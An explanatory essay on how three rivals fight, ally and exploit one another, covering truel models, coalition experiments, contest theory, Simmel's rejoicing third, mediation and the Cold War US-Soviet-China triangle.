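Bossert and colleagues think peace is plausible in a simultaneous truel of several rounds if the players can talk to each other, even if nobody can enforce it. A player who alone breaks the truce kills one rival, but that player and the other survivor shoot each other in the next round, and both die. Each player still has an incentive to break the truce, though, and if two do, the outcome depends on whom they shoot. Kilgour and Brams count the fragility of pacts among the findings that hold up well across different versions of the truel.

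### Populations and networks

If weak players often win truels, it is hard to see why animals would evolve to fight well. Archetti studies this puzzle with a model population in which random groups of three fight under Shubik's rule and the winners reproduce.

Suppose almost everyone in the population has accuracy *s*, and a weaker mutant with accuracy *w* appears. In a typical truel the mutant meets two ordinary players, who shoot at each other first, and it then wins the final duel with probability *w*/(*s* + *w*). An ordinary player facing two others like itself wins a third of the time, so the mutant does better than average if its accuracy is more than half of theirs. Both opponents shoot at a stronger mutant, which does better than average only if it is more than twice as accurate as they are, so small improvements in accuracy can never spread.

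The weakest type loses its advantage if too many of the contests are ordinary duels rather than truels. Archetti considers three types with accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The strongest type takes over if 10% of contests are truels, and the middle type takes over if 17% are. At 25% the three types rise and fall in an endless cycle, and at 40% the weakest takes over. These results come from a mathematical model, not from observations of animals, so they show only what could happen.

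M. Wegener and E. Mutlu published a model in 2021 in which players on a network fight truels with their neighbours, again with three levels of accuracy. In this model, the strongest type survives most often. Players aim at their strongest opponent but spare anyone of their own type, so when two strong players meet a weak one, the weak one is their only target. The weakest player therefore loses the protection it has in an ordinary truel. A third AI power would lose that protection too if the two leaders came to regard each other as the same type.

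## Which two of three will combine

The weakest player in a truel is safe because the two best shots fight each other, and it would lose that safety if they made a deal. In the 1950s, sociologists began to ask which deals three rivals would make if they were free to bargain. Their best-known prediction, called *weakness as strength*, is that the two weaker members of a triad combine against the strongest, and that both stronger members want the weakest as an ally.

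### Caplow's triads

Theodore Caplow, a sociologist, argued in 1956 that the initial distribution of strength is enough to predict coalitions, other things being equal. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, sets out Caplow's four assumptions:

- A stronger member of a triad can control a weaker one, and will try to.
- Each member wants control over the others, and prefers controlling two to controlling one.
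- Strength adds up, so a coalition is as strong as its two members together.
- There is always a situation before any coalition exists. If a stronger member then tries to force a weaker one into a coalition that is bad for it, the others will form a better one in opposition.

Each member therefore compares coalitions by how many other members it would control. The stronger partner controls the weaker, and both control the outsider if their combined strength is greater than the outsider's.

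| Strengths | Example (A, B, C) | Coalition Caplow predicts |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1, 1, 1 | Any pair |
| A strongest, B and C equal, A weaker than B plus C | 3, 2, 2 | B and C |
| A weakest, B and C equal | 1, 2, 2 | A with either B or C |
| A stronger than B plus C, B and C equal | 3, 1, 1 | None |
| A stronger than B, B stronger than C, A weaker than B plus C | 4, 3, 2 | C with either A or B |
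| A stronger than B, B stronger than C, A stronger than B plus C | 4, 2, 1 | None |

The 4-3-2 triad is the interesting case for a contest among unequal powers. A would control both of the others whichever one it joined. B would control both in a coalition with C, but only C in a coalition with A, so B has no reason to join A. C would be the junior partner in either coalition and would control only the outsider. A and B both want C as a partner, so C is the only member sure of a place in the winning coalition, though Caplow admitted that his assumptions did not determine which of them C would join.

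All this changes if A is stronger than B and C together, because weakness is an advantage only when the weak player's strength can change which side is stronger. In the 4-2-1 triad, B and C have a combined strength of three, so they gain nothing by uniting. A already controls both and has no motive to share that control. C would be better off as A's partner but has nothing to offer.

In 1959 Caplow added the cases in which A is exactly as strong as B and C combined, as in 3-2-1 and 2-1-1. B and C together can block A but cannot beat it, so Caplow expected A to ally with one of them.

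### The cheapest winning coalition

William Gamson, another sociologist, reached a similar result in 1961 by considering shares instead of control. He assumed that all players expect a partner to demand a share of the prize proportional to the resources it brings. A player then expects the largest share in the *cheapest winning coalition*, the one with just enough resources to win, because the player's contribution is the largest fraction of the total there. A coalition forms only if both partners prefer it.

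Suppose the players in the 4-3-2 triad are competing for a prize of 100.

| Coalition | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 57 | 43 | – |
| A and C | 67 | – | 33 |
| B and C | – | 60 | 40 |

A would like to join C, but B and C each get more by joining each other than by joining A. Gamson therefore predicts that B and C will combine, while Caplow also allowed for A and C. The theories differ because in Caplow's, C controls one person whoever its partner is, while in Gamson's, C gets less by joining A, who will demand two thirds of the prize.

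Shenoy shows that Caplow's theory can also favour B and C if tentative deals can break up. A deal between A and B gives way to one between B and C, because B would rather join C, and C would rather join B than be left out. The other two deals survive. If each pair is equally likely to start talking first, B and C end up together two thirds of the time, and A and C one third.

### Why a game theorist sees three equals

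If any two players can win together and the prize is the same for every pair, the particular strengths 4, 3 and 2 don't matter. Strengths of 1, 1 and 1, or of 100, 99 and 2, produce the same winning coalitions.

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, makes this precise. A player's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to the worth of the group, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive one by one. Here a single player is worth nothing, and any two or all three are worth 1, so the second to arrive always adds the full 1.

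| Order of arrival | Player who completes a winning coalition |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each player is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. In the 4-2-1 triad, A can win alone, so its value is 1 and the others' values are 0. Differences in strength affect the Shapley value only if they change which coalitions can win.

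On this view, C is no more attractive a partner than A in the 4-3-2 triad, so all three pairs should form equally often and split the prize evenly. If people consistently leave A out, the reason must be how they treat the numbers.

### Vinacke and Arkoff's board game

The psychologists Vinacke and Arkoff tested Caplow's predictions in 1957 with a simplified version of pachisi, a board game in which players race their pieces home. As Shenoy describes it, the experimenter threw a single die, and all three players moved at once, each by the number thrown times their own weight. The first to reach home won 100 points. At any time, two players could form a permanent alliance by agreeing how to split the prize. They then added their positions together and moved by their combined weight.

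Vinacke and Arkoff recorded 90 games for each of Caplow's six triads. Everyone moved on the same throw, so luck did not affect who won. Without an alliance, the heaviest player always won. An alliance won if its combined weight exceeded the outsider's.

| Weights (A, B, C) | No alliance | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 33 | 17 | 30 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 64 |
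| 1, 2, 2 | 11 | 24 | 40 | 15 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 62 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 9 | 20 | 59 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 60 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

(In the other two games with equal weights, all three players joined together.)

The results broadly support Caplow. In the 4-3-2 games, C was in an alliance 79 times out of 90, B 68 times and A only 29 times. But B and C allied about three times as often as A and C, which supports Gamson more than Caplow. In the 1-2-2 games, A was the weakest player and found a partner in 64 of 90.

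But some of the players seem not to have understood their position. In the two triads where A could beat both opponents together, nearly a third of the games still ended with an alliance. Fifteen of these 58 alliances were between B and C, who could not win even together. In the other 43, A gave away part of a prize it was certain to get.

### Kelley and Arrowood's objection

Kelley and Arrowood criticised Vinacke and Arkoff's experiment in 1960 and reported a new one of their own. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) summarises their critique. Vinacke and Arkoff's players met some triads in which a heavy weight brought power and others in which it did not, so they could easily have assumed that it also brought power in the 4-3-2 game. A strong player who wrongly felt secure might be slow to look for a partner, or might ask for too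 much. If this is right, the effect should fade once players see that their nominal strength is irrelevant.

Kline found that the early experiments had conflicting results. In some, the two weak players united and divided the prize in proportion to their resources, while in others all three pairs were equally common and split the prize evenly. Kline suspected that the procedures had influenced the results, because the strongest player won if nobody made a deal, participants were under pressure to close a deal quickly, and the prize was worth little to them. Wissink and colleagues cite an experiment in which the pattern of coalitions in the 4-3-2 game changed considerably after 10 to 70 rounds.

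Their own experiments removed most of these problems. Three landowners, A, B and C, had parcels of four, three and two acres, and a developer would pay €100,000 for at least five acres, so nobody could sell alone. All three made their opening offers at the same time, and participants were paid real money in proportion to their earnings in the game. B and C still made the deal in 35 of 52 groups in a laboratory and in 52 of 80 groups online. The pattern held among participants who had correctly answered questions about the rules, including which pairs could sell, so confusion cannot fully explain it.

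The opening offers show why C preferred B. In the laboratory, A claimed an average of 61% of the money in offers to C, while B claimed 58%. Even before seeing any offers, 55 of the 61 people in C's position approached B, and the other six approached A. In another study, with a 3-2-2 distribution, weak players said they expected a strong player to open by claiming 62% and another weak player to claim 53%.

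A could overcome this, but it had to offer more than B did. Across both experiments with actual bargaining, A got into the coalition in 20 of the 32 groups where its first offer was more generous than B's. It succeeded in 8 of the 28 groups where the two offers were equally generous, and in 17 of the 72 where B's was more generous. The deals A got were not very favourable to it. In the laboratory, it kept 54% in its coalitions with C, well below the 67% that a proportional split would give.

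The board game and the critique suggest that the weak player has an advantage because people think strength entitles a player to a larger share. C is attractive as a partner because the others expect it to ask for little. If C began to ask for as much as A, or if A learned to ask for less, the three would again be equals, as they are in the game theorist's analysis. In 2023, Wissink, Cantiani and colleagues reported experiments with another 915 groups in *Strength‐is‐weakness* and concluded that the effect depends on whether resources give a player a legitimate claim to be in the coalition.

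People's choice of partner also depends on whether the coalition is certain to win. De Young confirmed earlier findings that people choose weaker partners when victory is assured, so that they are the larger contributor, but try to build the strongest coalition when victory is only probable. States can seldom be sure of winning a serious conflict, which is a good reason not to expect them to behave like the landowners.

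### When the allies must fight each other

The landowners split the money and went home, which rival rulers often cannot do. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, recall the three men who shared power in Rome after Julius Caesar's death. In 36 BC Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest, while Mark Antony stayed out. Octavian then turned on Antony and won.

Economists study this problem with *contest models*, in which strength improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. In a common version, which Polborn and Polborn use, a side of strength *a* beats a side of strength *d* with probability

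*a*ᵅ/(*a*ᵅ + *d*ᵅ).

The exponent α measures how much strength affects the odds of winning. If α is 1, doubling a player's strength doubles its odds. If α is greater than 1, the contest has increasing returns, and doubling a player's strength more than doubles its odds.

Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found that two of three players with fixed strengths will ally against the third if and only if the contest has increasing returns. In the 4-3-2 triad with α = 1, B and C together beat A with probability 5/9, and B then beats C with probability 3/5. The alliance therefore leaves B with an overall chance of 1/3, the same as in a fight of each against all.

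It does when α = 1.5. The table gives each player's chance of taking the whole prize if the allies fight each other after winning, and compares it with the player's share under a peace that divides the prize in proportion to strength.

| Situation | A (4) | B (3) | C (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Each against all | 0.499 | 0.324 | 0.176 |
| A and B against C | 0.526 | 0.342 | 0.132 |
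| A and C against B | 0.546 | 0.261 | 0.193 |
| B and C against A | 0.417 | 0.377 | 0.206 |

If all three would otherwise fight each other, any alliance benefits both its members, and B and C are each other's best choice. This agrees with Skaperdas's finding that alliances tend to unite the weaker players against the strongest. But C prefers B because B will be easier to beat afterward, which is a new reason and doesn't depend on shares.

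If the alternative is peace, C prefers not to join anyone. A and B are then the only pair who both gain by combining, B by less than one percentage point, and C is their target. With the same strengths, C was the most popular ally in Caplow's triad. It becomes the target here only because the players start from a peace worth keeping and cannot trust each other afterwards.

A weak player has less to fear from a partner of its own size. In a 3-2-2 triad with the same exponent, B and C would each have a 30.3% chance of winning if they combined against A, up from a peacetime share of 28.6%. No other pairing would benefit both partners. Polborn and Polborn show in general that peace among three players can be broken by a coalition of the two weaker or the two stronger, and that the danger is greater when the three are closer to equal.

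### Peace through distrust

Distrust can also prevent alliances altogether. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied groups in which the stronger side always wins and the survivors may then eliminate one another. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two can eliminate the third, but the stronger partner would then eliminate the weaker. C therefore refuses to join A or B, B refuses to join A, and all three survive.

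Polborn and Polborn find this peace less secure than it looks, because a player can start a fight without first asking for help. Suppose strength matters a great deal, with α = 5, and B attacks A. C was happy with peace, which gave it 22% of the benefits, but peace is no longer available. C now has about a 9% chance of winning if it joins B, 5% if it waits and 3% if it joins A, so it joins B. B then ends up as the sole winner about two thirds of the time. Polborn and Polborn suggest a similar reading of the First World War, in which Serbia and Austria started a war that Russia and Germany would enter but were not keen to begin.

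At α = 1.5, C would do better to wait if A and B began to fight. It would then have about a 30% chance against the winner, which is more than it gets from either alliance or from peace.

### Allies who do not try very hard

The calculations so far assume that each player brings its whole strength to every fight. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, let the players choose how much effort to make, and that alone removes the case for an alliance. In their model, effort reduces a player's payoff by an amount that rises with the square of the effort.

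Three equal players compete for a prize worth 1. If each fights the other two, each wins a third of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.222 after the cost of effort. If two of them instead agree to defeat the third before fighting each other, reaching the final fight is worth only 0.375 to each ally, because that fight will be costly. The outsider needs to win only one fight to get the full prize.

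The allies therefore try less hard, and each is also tempted to leave the fighting to the other. Each ally's effort in the opening fight falls to less than half its level without the alliance, while the outsider's rises slightly. As a result, the alliance wins only 46% of the time, even though each ally is as strong as the outsider. Each ally's expected payoff drops to 0.151, and the outsider's rises to 0.412.

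Esteban and Sákovics then tested unequal strengths numerically. They found no distribution of strength in which two of three players would both want an alliance, and the player facing an alliance always gained from it. Making two players' interests more alike did not lead both to want an alliance either, unless their interests were identical. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, explains that this result is called the paradox of alliance formation because real states do form alliances.

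Models usually make alliances worthwhile by giving allies some benefit beyond the sum of their separate efforts. In *Stag hunt contests and alliance formation* (2018), allies' efforts multiply rather than add, which makes stable alliances possible. This might apply to two countries building an AI system together if one has the chips and the other the engineers. In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler find that rivalry inside an alliance can make the partners commit more to the common fight, with the weaker partner committing a larger proportion of its resources.

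Alliances also form more easily when the allies can share the winnings without fighting each other over them. Esteban and Sákovics report that in an earlier version of their model, which allowed this, alliances could form at least when the outsider was much weaker than the two allies together.

People form alliances in contest experiments, but they may not choose the partners a strategist would. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let players in a three-person contest decide whether to ally. Players with little motivation to fight had an incentive to ally and rely on a more determined partner, while strongly motivated players preferred to stand alone. Choosing to ally also seemed to make members try harder, so loyalty to the group may offset some of the free-riding the model predicts.

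## How a third party gains from two rivals

In some of the contests above, the weakest player did best by joining neither side and fighting the winner later. Sociologists call a party that profits from other people's quarrels the *rejoicing third*, or *tertius gaudens*. Simmel's *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (published in English in 1902) describes this as one of three roles open to the third member of a triad. The third member can also help the other two settle, as a mediator or arbitrator, or stir up their quarrel on purpose, which is known as *divide and rule*.

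### The impartial third

A mediator leaves the outcome to the two parties, while an arbitrator decides it for them. Simmel thinks mediators help mainly by changing the tone. When enemies argue face to face, each one's anger feeds the other's. A mediator who carries claims between them can leave the anger out. Each side also has a reason to argue from facts, because it wants to win the mediator over.

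Mediation can succeed only if peace is in both sides' interest and they can come to recognize this. The mediator must also be impartial, either by having no stake in the quarrel or by being equally close to both sides. Simmel expects people to prefer a mediator with no stake, since nobody can prove that two attachments are equal. For this reason, medieval Italian cities often took their judges from other cities. Arbitration needs even more trust, because both parties agree to accept the decision before they know what it is.

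### Why an impartial mediator may not be believed

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that having no stake can make a mediator useless. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002; final journal version 2003) models a mediator whose only tool is information about whether one side is willing to fight.

Suppose a holder has 60% of a territory and a challenger wants more of it. In a war, the holder would expect to end up with 40% of the territory and to suffer losses from the fighting equivalent to another 30%. The challenger's losses from the fighting could be anything from 0 to 40%, and only the challenger knows the figure. If it is below 20%, the challenger would rather fight than accept the present division. The mediator has a hint about whether it is below 20%, and the hint is right 60% of the time. The holder then proposes a new division. The table shows what follows from these numbers,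 which are Kydd's, if the holder believes the mediator.

| The mediator thinks the challenger is | The mediator says it is | Share the holder demands | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to fight | Unwilling to fight | 50% | 20% |
| Unwilling to fight | Willing to fight | 42% | 3% |
| Willing to fight | Willing to fight | 42% | 5% |
| Willing to fight | Unwilling to fight | 50% | 30% |

A mediator who only wants to prevent war will always say that the challenger is willing to fight. The holder can work this out, so it has no reason to listen.

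The holder will believe a mediator that also wants the holder to do well. In this example, if war would harm the mediator as much as the holder, the mediator will be honest if it values the holder's share about 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as the holder does. A mediator that values it less will exaggerate the danger, and one that values it more will play the danger down.

Kydd compares two warnings given by third parties. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig privately sympathised with Britain, and Galtieri did not believe the warning. In 1999 Russia, which was sympathetic to Serbia, told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević gave in. The comparison fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since NATO had also been bombing Serbia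 for months.

NATO would want a mediator who favoured Serbia, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was not bluffing. A challenger that is bluffing would prefer to have no mediator, but Kydd argues that it will accept one if everybody would take a refusal as a sign of weakness.

Even an honest mediator does not always make war less likely. In the example, the mediator sends each of its two messages half the time, so the average risk of war is 12.5%, the same as without mediation. If the challenger's cost could be as high as 70%, the holder would concede nothing without advice, and mediation would reduce the risk from 29% to 21%. If the cost could not exceed 30%, the holder would concede enough without advice to rule out war, and mediation would raise the risk from zero to 3%.

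Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator who favours one side will fail to get two suspicious parties to trust each other, as will one who cares only about cooperation. In a single encounter, the mediator needs some interest in the issue but a moderate position on it. Mediators may also be honest because lying would harm them later. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democratic governments are more credible mediators because their media are more likely to expose a deception.

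Simmel's mediator could therefore still be useful for calming an argument, or if it had a reputation to protect. Kydd's objection does not apply to arbitrators, because they decide the dispute instead of advising on it.

### Gaining by accident

A rejoicing third may not have to do anything. In one of Simmel's passive forms, two rivals restrain each other, and the third takes something that one of them would otherwise have contested. A truel player who fires into the air while the two better shots fight gains in a similar way.

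In the other case, one rival helps the third party in order to hurt its opponent, so the third party's gains depend on the rivals' strategies. Simmel says that England's early labour laws came partly from the Tories' spite against Liberal manufacturers. The workers benefited from a quarrel between two groups of richer people, but they had no hold over the Tories, who could lose interest whenever the quarrel cooled.

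### Gaining from a bidding war

A third party has more control when both rivals want its support and it can choose what to demand in return. As in Caplow's triads, it doesn't need to be strong, as long as its support can decide which side wins. Simmel notes that even tiny parties in a parliament can set harsh terms when the large ones are evenly matched.

Simmel's historical example is England, which stopped seeking territory on the continent and instead held the balance between France and Spain. It could influence both because it might join either. Simmel adds that this takes considerable power, because rivals respect power less when it is distant and held in reserve. A strong state can use the position too, as Nixon and Kissinger tried to do with Moscow and Beijing.

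The third party's risk depends on whether the rivals were already enemies or are in conflict only because they both want its support. Two shops competing for a customer have nothing left to fight over once the customer has bought. But if two hostile states are competing for an ally, the ally's choice may start a war that it will then have to fight in.

How much a rival must offer for the third party's support depends on whether the third party could really join either side. Suppose C's support will decide a contest that is worth 100 to A and 60 to B. If C doesn't care who wins, B will offer up to 60, so A must offer about 60. Now suppose that siding with B would do C harm equivalent to 50, perhaps because B wants C's territory. B's best offer is then worth only 10 to C, and A can win C's support for about 10. If the harm is greater than 60, B can't offer enough to make up for it, and A need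 only make C slightly better off than it would be by staying neutral.

Simmel makes the same point with a woman courted by two men. She is in the position of a rejoicing third but can't exploit it, because her feelings have already settled her choice and she can't bargain with it. In an earlier essay, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, he writes that a subordinate who depends entirely on two quarrelling superiors will often be crushed between them, and can profit only with some power and some freedom to use it. By this standard, a state whose army depends on A's weapons and spare parts is poorly placed to threaten to join B.

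### Dividing and ruling

A third party that divides and rules sets two others against each other, either to stop them from uniting against it or to weaken them both. The mildest method is to keep them apart before they think of uniting. Simmel notes that England's Norman kings scattered the estates of their great vassals, some of whom held land in as many as 21 counties, so that none could build a principality.

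In Simmel's account, the Incas split each conquered people into two nearly equal halves and gave each half a chief, ranking one chief slightly above the other. Two chiefs of equal rank could have shared command of a revolt, and a chief of much lower rank would have accepted the other's lead. With only a small difference in rank, one would insist on leading and the other would refuse to follow.

Simmel sets several conditions for this to work. Jealousy needs an object, so it works best on people who already have property or rank to compare. If the two victims would obviously do better to unite, they must also feel some hostility toward each other that goes beyond material interests. The instigator does best to stay out of sight. Simmel illustrates these shrewd observations with anecdotes but does not test them.

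If the third party has to intervene openly, Simmel advises supporting the stronger rival until the weaker is finished, and then turning on the stronger. An English statesman holding the balance of power would have done the opposite. This strategy makes sense only for a third party that is confident of beating the survivor alone, as Rome was in Greece. A weak state that tried it would be helping the stronger rival become able to conquer it.

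Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, explain how a ruler can divide people even when they are neither jealous nor deceived. In their model, citizens have to cooperate to remove a ruler who is robbing them. The ruler deters them by threatening to impose a punitive tax on anyone who proposes a revolt and to use the money to bribe the others.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Groups A and B each earn 10 a year, and the ruler takes 4 from each. If A proposes a revolt, the ruler can seize all of A's 10, give it to B and waive B's tax, which leaves B 14 better off this year. If B joins the revolt instead, it saves 4 this year and every year after. Suppose B values each year's income at 70% of the previous year's. The revolt is then worth 4/(1 − 0.7), or about 13.3, to B. This is less than 14, so B takes the bribe. A expects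 this and doesn't propose a revolt, so the ruler keeps taxing both groups and never has to pay the bribe.

If B were more patient and valued each year at 80% of the one before, the revolt would be worth 20 to it, and the ruler would need another 6 from elsewhere to buy B off. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise conclude that such rulers are more secure when they have foreign aid or income from natural resources and when their opponents are short-sighted.

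Simmel's conditions are therefore not all necessary. In the model, the ruler's method works even though it is no secret, and the two groups need not dislike each other. But the model assumes that the ruler can take one group's income to pay the other. A state seldom has that power over two others, so it would normally have to pay for the bribe itself, which makes divide and rule much more expensive between states than within one.

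### Losing the position

The third party's advantage disappears if the rivals unite. Simmel points out that customers gain when sellers compete but would be at the mercy of a cartel. Rivals can also remove the advantage without becoming friends. English shipbuilders and carpenters fought over which trade had the right to certain jobs, and an employer could threaten to give either trade's work to the other. One proposal was to fix a wage for each kind of job, whichever trade did it. The employer would still choose between the trades but could no longer use their rivalry to push wages down.

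An outright win by one rival can also endanger the third party. In the last section's contest among players with strengths of 4, 3 and 2 (with α = 1.5), C had a 22% chance under peace and about a 30% chance if it waited while A and B fought, assuming the fight left the winner's strength unchanged. C's chance rises to 54% if the winner loses half its strength, but falls to 13% if the winner takes over the loser's strength. A third party should therefore hope for a long war that badly weakens its rivals, and has good reason to step in if one of them is about to win quickly and take over the other's strength.

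Finally, the two rivals may turn on the third. Poland signed non-aggression pacts with the Soviet Union in 1932 and with Germany in 1934, and tried to avoid siding with either against the other. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland, and they invaded the following month. Their hostility had given Poland more freedom to act, but did not stop them from making a deal when both could gain.

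### Brokers who separate and brokers who join

Simmel's rejoicing third reappears in modern research on business networks. In a 1992 book, the sociologist Ronald Burt argued that a person gains an advantage by standing between people who have no direct contact with each other. He called the gaps between such people *structural holes*. A broker who fills one can control what each side learns and play the two off against each other, even if they are not enemies. But the broker loses this advantage if the two sides start talking directly.

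David Obstfeld proposed a different kind of broker in 2005, the *tertius iungens*, or third who joins. This broker introduces people or helps those who already know each other work together. AcaWiki's *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation* summarises Obstfeld's study of a carmaker's design division, in which 152 of 440 professional staff answered a survey. People who were more inclined to bring others together were more involved in innovations, as were people whose contacts already knew one another. Obstfeld argues that separated contacts may be a good source of ideas, but people have to cooperate to carry them out.

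The study shows a correlation within one company, and colleagues have more to gain from each other's success than rival states do. Still, it suggests that a third party can sometimes profit from a settlement between the other two. Obstfeld distinguishes a broker who introduces two sides and steps back from one who stays on to coordinate them. The second kind keeps some influence after the two sides have met.

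A broker can also do both. *Brokerage as a process* (Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis, 2014) separates a broker's position in a network from what the broker does with it. *How Do Brokers Broker?*, a study of how people pass on information, found that brokers were more likely than people in close-knit networks to act as go-betweens in short-term dealings with colleagues outside their usual circle. They showed the opposite tendency with long-term contacts, perhaps because people who deal with a broker for years have time to notice they are being kept apart.

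## The triangle of the United States, the Soviet Union and China

The best-known broker among states is the United States in the early 1970s, when it had better relations with both the Soviet Union and China than they had with each other. In *The Strategic Triangle*, Dittmer (1981) used this episode to develop a model of relations among three states, which scholars still use.

### Dittmer's model

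Mutual dependence defines any strategic triangle, but Dittmer's model also requires each state to recognise that all three matter strategically. Tancredi, in *Estados Unidos, China e Rússia*, gives the further condition that each state must see the others as independent players. By that test, there was no triangle while Washington regarded China as a Soviet dependency.

Dittmer treats each relationship as a series of exchanges, which can be beneficial or harmful and equal or unequal. For most purposes, it is enough to mark each relationship as friendly (plus) or hostile (minus). The three relationships can then form four patterns. Dittmer described three of these patterns in 1981 and later added the fourth, in which all three relationships are hostile.

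| Pattern | Signs | Who gets on with whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ménage à trois | + + + | All three are friendly |
| Romantic triangle | + + − | A pivot is friendly with two suitors, who are hostile to each other |
| Stable marriage | + − − | Two partners are friendly with each other and hostile to an outcast |
| All hostile | − − − | Nobody is friendly with anybody |

The ménage à trois is the best pattern for the three states taken together, because it provides cooperation with the least sacrifice. But Tancredi explains that each state has reason to be nervous, because the other two may be friendlier with each other than they seem and could combine against it. Each state would therefore rather be the pivot.

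The remaining positions can be ranked by assuming that a state wants good relations with as many of the others as possible and, if the number of its friends is the same, prefers the other two to be on bad terms with each other.

| Rank | Position | Friendly with | The other two are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pivot | Both | Hostile |
| 2 | Member of a ménage à trois | Both | Friendly |
| 3 | Partner | One | Hostile |
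| 4 | Suitor | One | Friendly |
| 5 | Foe (all hostile) | Neither | Hostile |
| 6 | Outcast | Neither | Friendly |

The ranking suggests a sensible strategy for each player. The pivot, like Simmel's rejoicing third, should stay on good terms with both suitors and give neither a reason to reconcile with the other. A suitor can offer the pivot more than its rival does, or try to reconcile with the rival so that it depends less on the pivot. A partner has to reassure its ally, since losing it could mean becoming the outcast. The outcast should try to win over one of the partners. If the marriage is unequal, the weaker partner is the better target because it may be persuaded to balance against the stronger.

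States try to make a favourable pattern permanent with a treaty or a shared ideology. According to Dittmer, periodic crises then test these commitments, and the pattern changes if the commitments fail.

### Why the pivot's favourite pattern is unstable

Structural balance theory, which began with the psychologist Fritz Heider in the 1940s, uses the same plus and minus signs but is less encouraging for the pivot. Its rules are that the friend of my friend is my friend and the enemy of my enemy is my friend. A triangle follows these rules, and is called balanced, if the product of its three signs is positive. The ménage à trois and the stable marriage are balanced, but the romantic triangle and the all-hostile triangle are not, and the theory predicts that at least one sign in each of them will change.

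Dittmer's ranking describes what one state would like, while balance theory describes the pressure on all three relationships. In a romantic triangle, the pivot has its first choice, but the two suitors have only their fourth. If the suitors reconcile, all three states get their second choice. If one suitor instead persuades the pivot to drop the other, that suitor and the pivot get their third choice and the other suitor becomes an outcast. So even by Dittmer's ranking, both suitors have good reason to want a different arrangement.

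The ranking alone does not explain why hostility lasts. Any two hostile states would move up by becoming friends, so every triangle should end as a ménage à trois. In practice, states quarrel over territory, ideology and the fear of invasion, and the model takes these quarrels as given. A romantic triangle can last while the suitors have reasons to quarrel besides the pivot and each fears losing the pivot more than it resents sharing it.

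### From alliance to border war

The signs changed several times during the Cold War. They summarize relations only crudely, especially those between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were never simply friendly.

| Period | US–Soviet | US–Chinese | Soviet–Chinese | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | − | − | + | Stable marriage, with the US as outcast |
| Late 1960s | − | − | − | All hostile |
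| 1972 to about 1978 | + | + | − | Romantic triangle, with the US as pivot |
| 1979 to 1981 | − | + | − | Stable marriage, with the Soviet Union as outcast |
| 1982 to the mid-1980s | − | + | Easing | China moves towards the pivot |
| Spring 1989 | + | + | + | Ménage à trois |

China and the Soviet Union became allies in 1950 and were quarrelling openly by the early 1960s. In 1965 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a joint campaign in support of North Vietnam, and Mao Zedong turned it down. *The New Balance in Asia* describes Mao's alternative as a dual adversary strategy, which meant opposing both superpowers. Dittmer's model does not easily explain this choice, because the strategy put China in one of the model's two worst positions.

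In March 1966, American and Chinese ambassadors met in Warsaw and agreed in effect that neither country would escalate the Vietnam War to the other's direct disadvantage. Soviet leaders suspected collusion and moved offensive forces into Mongolia, a few hundred miles from Beijing. Over the next few years, Soviet pressure did much to bring about the Sino-American alignment that Soviet leaders had feared.

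The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 alarmed Beijing, because Moscow then claimed a right to intervene in any communist country where it thought socialism was in danger. In November the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, invited the incoming Nixon administration to resume the suspended Warsaw talks, but Beijing called them off the day before they were due to start. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Soviet troops ambushed a Chinese unit there on 15 March, and the losses were heavier.

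Moscow then demanded border talks by 13 September and issued a series of threats. Dittmer quotes an account by Coral Bell, a scholar of international relations, in which Soviet officials hinted to the Americans that they would like them to acquiesce in a strike on China, possibly a nuclear one. The Americans rebuffed them, and Beijing learned of the approach and the rebuff. The two strongest players had come close to discussing a deal against the weakest, but it failed because the United States preferred to keep China in the game.

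The border talks opened on 20 October 1969 and deadlocked at once. The Soviet build-up near the Chinese border went on until at least 1972 and reached about fifty divisions.

### Washington as pivot

When all three states are hostile to one another, any two can improve their positions by pairing up. China was clearly weaker than the Soviet Union, and Tancredi reports Dittmer's view that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought it best to side with the weaker rival, which would feel more threatened and need more help.

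China took about 18 months after the Soviet threats of 1969 to commit to an opening to the United States. *Managing the Strategic Triangle* (Levin and Pollack, 1984) records a suggestion that the delay reflected strong resistance inside China. Dittmer deliberately left domestic politics out of his model, so it can explain why an opening made sense but not why it took so long.

Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. That May, Nixon attended a summit in Moscow, where he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit the two countries' nuclear missiles.

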